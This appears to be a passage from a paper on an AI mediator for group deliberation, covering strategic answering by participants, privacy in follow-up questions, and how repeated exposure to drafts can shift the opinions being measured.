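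Participants may answer strategically. Suppose the fifth member would honestly rate A at 5.2 and B at 5.4, while the other four rate A at 6 and B at 5. The minimum rule selects A, but the fifth member can get B by rating A at 1. Rankings limit the effect of exaggeration, although people can still misreport the order. Relying on predictions does not remove the problem, because participants can also exaggerate in the opinions they write. Repeating a question may reveal careless answers, but participants who answer strategically can do so consistently.

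Follow-up questions can intrude on people's privacy. The easiest way to find out why participant 5 might resent excluding people on benefits is to ask whether they have received benefits, which they may not want to share. The mediator can get much of what it needs by asking whether they would accept a particular sentence, without requiring a reason. It should show predictions and corrections only to the person they concern. In a group of five, even an anonymous objection can reveal who made it, so participants should be able to check how the mediator plans to describe their objections before others see the description.

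Finally, reading drafts can change the opinions the mediator is trying to measure. A participant may learn about a compromise they had not considered, or come to accept a phrase after seeing it several times. Some change is a legitimate aim of deliberation, and the final vote should reflect people's views at that point. To judge the original predictions, researchers can collect a few ratings at the start, show drafts in random order, and compare participants who read many drafts with those who read few. If approval rises with the number of drafts people have read, the later ratings partly measure the effect of the process.
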